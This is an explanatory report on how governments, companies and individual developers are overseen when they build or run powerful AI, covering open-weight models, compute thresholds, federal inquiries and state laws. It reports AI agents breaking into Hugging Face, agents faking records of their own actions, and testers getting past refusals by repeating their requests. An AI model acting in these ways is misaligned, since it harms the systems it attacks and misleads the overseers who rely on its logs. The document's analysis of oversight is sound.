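# Transparency and Oversight of Powerful AI: What Governments, Companies and Individual Developers Owe

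## Who can build and run powerful AI, and what oversight means

Powerful AI usually means a general-purpose model, which is a single computer program trained on very large amounts of text and other data. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm Moonshot AI build the best-known models. Public bodies, including ministries, armies, police forces and public universities, use such models and sometimes help to build them. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, credits the Chinese model GLM-4.6 jointly to the company Z.ai and Tsinghua University. Individual developers, working alone or in informal groups, also train, modify or publish models without the backing of a company or public body.

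Each of these actors can do up to three things with a model, at enormously different costs: train a new one from scratch, modify an existing one to change its behaviour, and run a finished one by giving it input and using the output. A law that covers only training will miss nearly everything an individual does.

### What training, modifying and running take

A model consists mostly of its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the numerical parameters that define its behaviour. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, first until the model's output fits the training data and then until it fits what the developer wants. The usual measure of this work is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

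Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, though it marks that figure as speculative. A single graphics card that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would need roughly 1,800 years to train Kimi K2.5 and nearly 160,000 years to train Grok 4. Developers finish in weeks or months because they run thousands of specialised chips at once, which no private person can pay for.

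But more compute does not reliably produce a better model. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and Grok 4 scores 147 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and their margins of error overlap almost entirely. Yet if the estimates are roughly right, xAI used about 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 half a year later. Training compute is therefore a better guide to a model's expense than to its ability, which is a difficulty for laws that use it as a coverage threshold, the level above which their duties apply.

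Fine-tuning, the main way to modify a model, continues its training on a smaller set of examples, usually with a tiny fraction of the original compute. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues say that removing these refusals takes minimal cost and effort once the weights are available. They also point to research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

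Running a model is cheap per use, but the biggest models do not fit on a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, has around three trillion parameters, and running it independently requires very powerful hardware, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory. An individual can instead rent a server by the hour or wait for smaller models to improve. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance within a year or less.

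### Closed and open-weight models

Whether an outsider can modify a model or run it unobserved depends mostly on where the weights are. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its servers, and users reach the model only through the developer's website, app or programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, block requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on a private machine and change them.

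People often call such models "open source", which in science and software traditionally means that everyone can see the code, data and methods. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or much of the code, so users can alter the model but not rebuild it. Özcan and colleagues conclude that the term often overstates how transparent the developer has been.

Release is also permanent. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer cannot undo a release or make users switch to a corrected version. People with bad intentions have good reason to keep the old one. Licences do little to prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

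The safeguards in a downloaded model are often weak to begin with. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave DeepSeek V4-Pro a series of hacking exercises. The model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models used for comparison.

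AISI also lists benefits of open release. An organisation can keep its data on its own machines, no supplier can change or retire the model it uses, and some safety research is only possible with the weights. Hugging Face, the main site where people publish open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. People have long disagreed about whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the most capable models.

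### What one person can do with a downloaded model

Open weights are the reason individuals belong in a discussion of powerful AI. Someone who could never pay for a training run can download the trained model, and the company that paid for the training can no longer control how it is used.

In a recent experiment, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to find the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This was a controlled test by skilled researchers, and the price alone is no evidence that a novice could have done the same, but a great many people could afford $1,000.

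Other runs cost far less. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated network attack used 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. AISI estimated that an attempt of the same length would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

In July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. Most of the 200,000 must be small models or variants of someone else's, so it would be wrong to treat every hobbyist as a potential attacker with a frontier model. Any oversight scheme that covers individuals has to find the few cases that matter among all of these.

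### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are months behind closed ones, so the discussion has to include individuals now. The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a set of tests and find the date when a closed model first reached it.

Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index and averages the result over several months. AISI looks only at cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws or breaking encryption, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulations than short tasks and because a model may stall from poor long-range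 planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

Newer figures exist for both kinds of measurement. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applied a cyber version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3 in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and counted the days back from 3 December.

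| Source | Date | Abilities tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |

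These numbers do not establish a trend. AISI and Barry used different tests on different models, so the change from "4 to 7" to "6 to 7" doesn't prove that the gap widened over the summer. The gap also depends on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, only because a month had passed. A single model can also trail by different amounts on different abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, then about four months old, but similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, then about six months old.

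The gap may be about to grow. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models, could slip to as much as nine months behind. It cites tighter American controls on chips and rented computing, and new defences against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. This projection relies on press reports, and none of the 2026 measurements in the table comes to nine months. Closed models have clearly improved, however. Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 174 on Epoch's index for Claude Fable 5.2, about 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made that month.

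All five measurements start from the day a closed model was released publicly. As Raschka notes, developers may have had the same abilities privately for some time before release, so the gap to the companies' internal models is probably longer.

Whether open models trail closed ones by three months or nine matters less for oversight than it may seem. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. A rule that binds only the companies offering closed models would provide roughly that much time for any given ability, as long as someone keeps publishing open models at the present pace.

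### Transparency, oversight and accountability

Much of the argument about what these actors owe depends on the differences between transparency, oversight and accountability, which people often treat as synonyms. Transparency means making information about a model, its developer or its use available to the public, a regulator or another reviewing body. Oversight is the power of an outside body to inspect, question, correct or stop what an actor does with AI. Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

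An actor can be transparent without being open to outside verification or facing penalties. By mid-2025 Meta had published a framework for judging the risks of its models, which is a kind of transparency. Özcan and colleagues observe that it then released its most advanced open-weight series without a public assessment against that framework. Outsiders could not verify whether Meta had followed its own rules, and because the rules were voluntary, breaking them would have carried no penalty in itself.

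These terms are even harder to apply to models with open weights. Seger and colleagues count "enabling external oversight" among the advantages of open release, and independent researchers can indeed study a downloaded model more closely than a closed one. But this is at most half of oversight as defined above, because the researchers can inspect the model but cannot correct or stop what a stranger does with another copy of it.

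It remains to decide whether duties should depend on who the actor is, what the model can do, or what someone does with it. Suppose a police force, a software company and a student each download the same open-weight model and fine-tune it to find security flaws. If duties depend on the actor, the police may have to publish what they are doing and the company may have to keep records, while the student owes nothing, although all three have much the same tool. If duties depend on capability, all three owe the same, but somebody has to find out that the modified models exist and then test them. If duties depend on use, none of them owes anything until one of them uses the tool on a network without permission, which may be too late for the network's owner.

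Governments have not settled on one of these answers, and some of their choices don't fit any of them neatly. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but no open ones so far, so a developer can fall outside it by releasing a model's weights publicly.

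## How much scrutiny each actor faces without any AI law

Default scrutiny is the scrutiny an actor faces from ordinary laws and institutions when no AI-specific rule is in force. A company that trains a model also employs people, signs contracts and can end up in court, while a ministry has to explain itself to a legislature. Someone working alone at home faces neither kind of scrutiny, and officials generally need a reason to enter the home. Default scrutiny matters because a new AI law may only need to cover what existing laws miss.

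### The default-scrutiny argument

The argument that companies and governments face more default scrutiny than individuals has five steps:

1. Ordinary institutions can check an actor when outsiders can find out what it is doing, make it hand over records, and punish or stop it.
2. Outsiders can do much of this to a company, because it has employees, investors and files, and because prosecutors and private parties can sue it.
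3. They can do much of it to a democratic government, through elections, legislatures, courts and laws that open official records to the public.
4. They can do little of it to an individual before harm occurs, because an individual has no staff, publishes no accounts, need not keep records and has privacy rights against the state.
5. So companies and governments face more scrutiny by default than individuals do.

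This is a reconstruction from views that people have mostly defended separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, come close to the claim about companies when they observe that US law has regulated corporate entities for centuries, often with considerable success. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the point more bluntly at a hearing in September 2026, saying that every American corporation that makes a faulty product has to pay for the harm (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

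The conclusion is only a comparison, so it doesn't justify new duties for individuals unless one also shows that individuals can do enough harm to warrant them. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose nearly the opposite. They want rules for the most advanced AI to cover large developers, of which they count five to ten in the United States.

### Companies

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its finances and the main risks to its business. Anthropic applied to do so on 26 October 2026. In its filing, the company warned that it would probably stay under disproportionate government scrutiny and that a federal investigation could lead to large costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). These filings are meant to protect investors, so they cover a dangerous model mainly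 as a threat to earnings. A company that raises its money privately avoids most of these filings.

Financial auditors also have a narrow job, which is to check the accounts. A company pays its auditor but cannot choose which week of the year the auditor examines. No ordinary rule requires anyone to audit a model, so outside examination of one tends to depend on the company's permission. After OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spend six days studying what the agents had done. METR took no payment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), but METR's assessment mostly covered a single week and did not establish when OpenAI first noticed the problem. In a 2026 letter citing the New York Times,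 Senator Blumenthal's office accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the review.

Employees see things that nobody chose to show them. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, announced his resignation in September and wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Hawley cited such warnings in a letter to OpenAI dated the next day. Reporters and independent researchers add to what insiders reveal. Blumenthal's letter mentions researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website.

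Lawsuits can force out much more. In discovery, the stage before a trial, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can also investigate before they sue. The response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how they escalate:

- On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states.
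- About two months later California served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced.
- In November California sued under its unfair-competition law and asked for money and a ban on the practices it objects to, according to the Russian trade site Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

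California did not need an AI law to bring that suit, though its claims remain allegations. Discovery is slow, judges often let companies keep what they hand over confidential, and a settlement can end the case before the public learns much.

Some plaintiffs want courts to halt or restrict AI development. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing frontier models without third-party oversight. Sostav also reports a suit in which Public Citizen and other nonprofits seek a pause at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Such an order is much harder to get than to request, but there is at least an identifiable company to name in it.

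### The FTC and Senate inquiries

Two federal investigations in 2026 show what existing powers can do to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer. The agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

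On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand is more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Infobae reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands and that the inquiry also includes METR. By early November the FTC had announced no action against either Anthropic or OpenAI.

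Section 6(b) of the FTC's founding statute lets it order companies to write reports about their business without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. On 28 October it sent orders to nine companies about their use of personal data in setting prices and pay. The companies have 45 days to answer, and the orders cover chats, employees' own devices and material in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). The FTC could presumably use the same power to ask AI developers about their models.

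But these powers cover commerce. A law against misleading or mistreating consumers doesn't easily apply to an unreleased model that breaks into another company's servers. That is probably one reason the FTC asked for marketing materials, since a company that advertises its safety can be deceptive about it. The agency has little authority over a hobbyist who sells nothing or a government ministry.

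The Senate inquiry is broader but has less force. Hawley chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. OpenAI responded publicly that it had already investigated and published a detailed report.

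A senator's letter is only a request unless a committee backs it with a subpoena. House members had earlier asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August and received some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. A follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office complains that OpenAI's answer pointed to a conference talk, a blog post and other published material. Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing on 30 September, but Krishnan reports that it ended without agreement on next steps.

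The FTC can go to court if a company refuses to answer its inquiry, but it keeps most of what it collects confidential unless it sues. Senators can publish what they learn from theirs and hold televised hearings, but they learn less if the company doesn't cooperate.

### Governments

On paper, a democratic government has more people checking it than any company does. Voters can remove its leaders, although they rarely vote on one issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in that month's midterms. The election gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate surveillance and government technology as well as AI companies, so the election's most direct effect on AI oversight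 is to change who can issue subpoenas.

Legislators can obtain records that the executive branch would rather keep private. In November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released files showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The figures ended on 11 May, so they were about six months old when the public saw them.

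Courts can order an agency to stop breaking the law, but only if someone with a right to sue brings a case. That right is hard to establish when the programme is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who feared secret surveillance had no right to sue, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. Anyone who suspects that an intelligence agency is using AI on them would face the same difficulty.

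Freedom-of-information law lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. But agencies can withhold classified material, and they cannot release records they didn't keep. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no record of how officials used the model. This requirement protects state secrets, but it also removes a second set of records that an investigator might have wanted.

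Auditors and inspectors general can see some of what agencies keep secret. The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress, and inspectors general work inside the agencies with access to internal files. Both mainly recommend changes and cannot order an agency to make them. The president can also dismiss most inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

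Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that existing checks are weak where governments have exclusive powers: the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement. Much of this activity is secret, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to follow it. Outsiders can therefore find out quite a lot about a chatbot on a tax agency's website but very little about a model that picks military targets.

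The argument that governments face more scrutiny than individuals also assumes a democracy with independent courts, and it is much weaker in a state without them. AEI's *Transparency like charity begins at home* raises the related question of what standard of transparency democratic governments should meet when they demand so much of it from developers.

### Individuals

American police usually need a warrant to search someone's home or computer. To get one, they have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime and say where they intend to look. Nobody can order a general inspection of hobbyists' hard drives to see what models are on them. Apart from special cases such as tax, people also have no duty to keep records of what they do, so an official who does search may find nothing useful.

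Individuals can also sometimes refuse to give investigators the documents they do have, because the constitutional right against self-incrimination can protect them when producing a document would itself amount to testimony. The Supreme Court decided in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot use this right to withhold its papers.

These protections exist for good reasons unrelated to AI, and they do not make anyone immune. Someone who uses a model to break into a network, commit fraud or make a weapon commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. Victims can also sue, although a private person may have far too little money to pay for the damage. The main weakness is that police and courts mostly act after an attempt or a loss, and they first have to work out who did it.

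An individual may face more accountability than a company under hacking laws, which mostly punish people who intentionally enter a system without permission. These laws fit a person who tells an agent to attack a hospital better than they fit a company whose agents attacked someone on their own during a test. Hawley has proposed legislation to change this. It would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. It would also make users liable when they deploy agents recklessly.

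### Where the argument weakens

Companies and governments face more kinds of scrutiny than individuals, but it is less clear that outsiders know more about them. A large organisation has many potential witnesses, but also confidentiality agreements, press officers and lawyers, and a government can make it a crime to reveal classified information. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* claims that AI companies have become more secretive as their power has grown.

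Lawyers may even affect whether an investigation continues, and few hobbyists have a legal team. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's legal team contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer.

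A hobbyist who publishes everything, including the model's weights, may be easier to inspect than a company, because outsiders can query the model themselves. By contrast, MeriTalk reports that Hawley complained in a letter that the researchers OpenAI invited in could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. Publishing weights only allows scrutiny of developers who choose to publish, and outsiders still can't see what those developers do with the model in private.

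Comparing how much scrutiny each actor already faces cannot settle which of them needs new rules, because the scrutiny an actor ought to face depends on what it can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and a company that can spend this much can affect millions of users at once. A government can imprison people and go to war. Either could face far more scrutiny than a student and still face too little for what it can do.

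Open-weight models increase what an individual can do without adding anyone who might notice. In the past, people with little power also had little oversight, but that match becomes harder to rely on as the models improve.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Much of the default scrutiny of large organisations comes from the people inside them. An official can delay an order that looks illegal, a soldier can refuse it, and either can tell a reporter or a legislator. Forethought argues that governments will lose part of this check as they replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that do as they are told.

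Forethought gives the example of South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and troops entered the parliament building. It says that various commanders refused orders and that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That isn't certain, because legislators also voted within hours to end martial law. But the vote might not have happened if every unit had done all it could to stop it. An army of obedient machines could have made the president's orders much harder to resist.

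Forethought also thinks that large bureaucracies restrain leaders by being slow. Ten thousand officials take time to instruct, and some will misunderstand or object. A leader who used AI systems instead could avoid most of this delay and resistance. The same applies to companies, although Forethought considers the problem worse in governments because of their size and monopoly on legitimate violence.

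Forethought itself makes a good counterargument, that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they write out much of their reasoning and create records automatically. Other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. An instruction to an AI system at least passes through a computer that can store it, unlike an illegal order that an official gives someone in a corridor, which may leave no trace.

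The reply depends on someone keeping the logs and showing them to an outsider. Forethought wants the law to require comprehensive logging of government AI use, which would be unnecessary if agencies could be trusted to do it anyway. Logs can also be wrong. MeriTalk reports that in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated in the Hugging Face case, an agent successfully faked a record of its own actions, though METR called the faking it found small-scale.

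Even a perfect log mostly helps afterwards. A commander's refusal to storm a parliament affects what happens that night, but an auditor might not read the log until a month later, possibly under a new regime. To replace that refusal, developers would have to build AI systems that reject unlawful orders, and a government would have to agree to use them.

Automation does little to change the scrutiny faced by someone working alone, who never had colleagues who could refuse to take part or report anything. But it could make companies more like individuals in this respect. If five people with a few thousand AI agents can do the work of a large firm, they have the same power as that firm with far fewer potential witnesses.

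### One dangerous model, three holders

Suppose a defence ministry, a biotechnology company or one person fine-tunes an open-weight model until it gives expert help with making a dangerous virus. They keep it on their own machines and have not used it to hurt anyone. Their country has institutions like those of the United States but no AI law.

| Holder | Who would know | Who could demand records | Who could stop it |
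|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Staff and contractors with security clearance, perhaps a few legislators | Legislative committees, auditors, the ministry's inspector general, sometimes a court | The minister or head of government; the legislature, by cutting funds or changing the law; a court, if the work is illegal and someone can sue |
| Company | Engineers and managers, perhaps investors | Consumer-protection agencies, prosecutors, legislative committees, anyone with a viable lawsuit | Its management; a court, if a regulator, prosecutor or plaintiff shows that it is breaking the law |
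| One person | Possibly nobody else | Police and prosecutors, once they have grounds to suspect a crime | The person; police and a court, after finding evidence of a crime |

The company is probably the easiest to catch, because an engineer worried about the model can go to a regulator or a newspaper, and usually risks losing a job rather than going to prison. Stopping the company might be harder. It doesn't deceive a consumer or break into a computer simply by having the model, so a prosecutor would need to find some other law it had broken.

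More bodies have a right to the ministry's records, but they can request them only if they know the project exists. A freedom-of-information request would probably produce nothing, and an employee who leaked details of the project could go to prison. If the minister wants to keep the model, stopping the work may take a majority in the legislature.

Scrutiny of an individual depends on somebody finding out what they are doing. The police have strong powers once they have evidence, and one person can't hold them off for long with lawyers or claims of secrecy. But possessing a powerful model is probably not a crime in itself, so the evidence would have to come from something else, such as a threat to a neighbour or a suspicious order for laboratory supplies.

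If the person instead uploads the weights to a public site, strangers can find the model, test it and report it within hours. The site can delete the page, and the police may learn who posted it, but people who have already downloaded the model still have their copies, and nobody knows who they are.

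## How laws decide which developers are covered

AI laws would rarely add scrutiny of a person who fine-tunes a dangerous model at home. Laws on the most capable models set a threshold for coverage, and most of their requirements don't apply to anyone below it. Legislators have mainly based these thresholds on four things: the compute that went into a model, the developer's revenue, the developer's spending on AI research, and what the model can do when tested. Only capability tests are a direct check for danger, while the other three are proxies that officials can verify more easily.

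### What each trigger lets through

Laws most often use training compute to decide which developers they cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that compute appeals to legislators because capability tends to rise with it, and because a developer can estimate the total before training starts and so knows early whether a law will apply. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms let developers build highly capable models below a fixed threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 are similarly capable, but Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, the main European threshold, and Grok 4 with more than 10²⁶, the usual American one. A compute test also tends to miss people who fine-tune someone else's finished model, because fine-tuning takes so little compute.

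Revenue is easy to look up, and a revenue test spares start-ups. But the test misses developers that build powerful models without selling much, such as a state laboratory or a group that gives its weights away. It can also miss a rich company such as Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 that planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system.

A test based on research spending would cover a company like that. It would miss a developer that reached similar ability cheaply, for instance by distilling a rival's model. Someone would also have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as AI research.

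A law that covers models based on their capabilities will miss any model that nobody has tested. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, defined a category of large models that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But until the Commerce Department could write a technical definition, the order based its reporting duties on training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

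How a law combines its tests can matter as much as the thresholds it sets. Bullock and colleagues illustrate this with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The May 2024 version covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, legislators changed it to require both more than 10²⁶ operations *and* a training cost over $100 million. With this change, the bill would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper, instead of more models as algorithms improved.

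### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

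Commission guidelines from July 2025 also set a lower threshold of 10²³ training operations. They generally treat a model above that threshold as general-purpose, with lighter duties, if it can produce language, images or video. A separate rule deals with people who modify existing models.

These duties fall on the "provider", which the Act defines as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even for free. An individual, a university and a ministry can therefore all be providers. But placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist could argue that the duties don't apply to them.

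The Act also has exemptions that matter more to public bodies than to individuals. It does not cover models used only for scientific research, or AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities, but these exemptions exclude much of the government activity that Forethought considers hardest for outsiders to check.

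### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to a "frontier developer". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's public collection of AI laws, defines this as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

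A hobbyist who adds a few hours of training to another company's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer. The count includes the compute used for the original training and any later fine-tuning, but the definition also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A court would probably not treat the hobbyist as having used the compute that the other company spent on the original training.

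SB 53 doesn't define "person", but two law firms read it broadly. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* uses "anyone", and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "people". The bill's wording supports this reading. The drafters wrote "natural person" where they meant only human beings, so "person" alone should cover both humans and companies. An individual who trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a short report before releasing it and tell the state about serious incidents. The heavier duties would not apply unless the individual had $500 million in revenue.

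The definitions contain no exception for universities, but it is less clear whether they cover public bodies. SB 1047 left governments out by defining "person" as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. SB 53 has no such definition, but California courts hesitate to apply a general word like "person" to public bodies when this would limit their sovereign powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under California's False Claims Act, and a state laboratory could try the same argument. States mostly cannot regulate federal agencies, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

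New York and Illinois use much the same tests as California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a June 2026 federal draft with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and finds that the draft defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer largely as the three state measures do. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue.

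New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Amendments then replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Illinois's general statute on interpreting state laws allows "person" to include individuals and public bodies as well as companies, so the word itself would not exclude a hobbyist.

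Utah's HB 286 used the same 10²⁶ and $500 million tests. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the leading federal bill on frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The text in US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, each with more duties than the one below:

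- A frontier developer is an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period.

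*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, calls the act a risk-based framework. But the act covers developers based on compute and sets their obligations based on money, so a developer's tier doesn't depend on any test of what its model can do.

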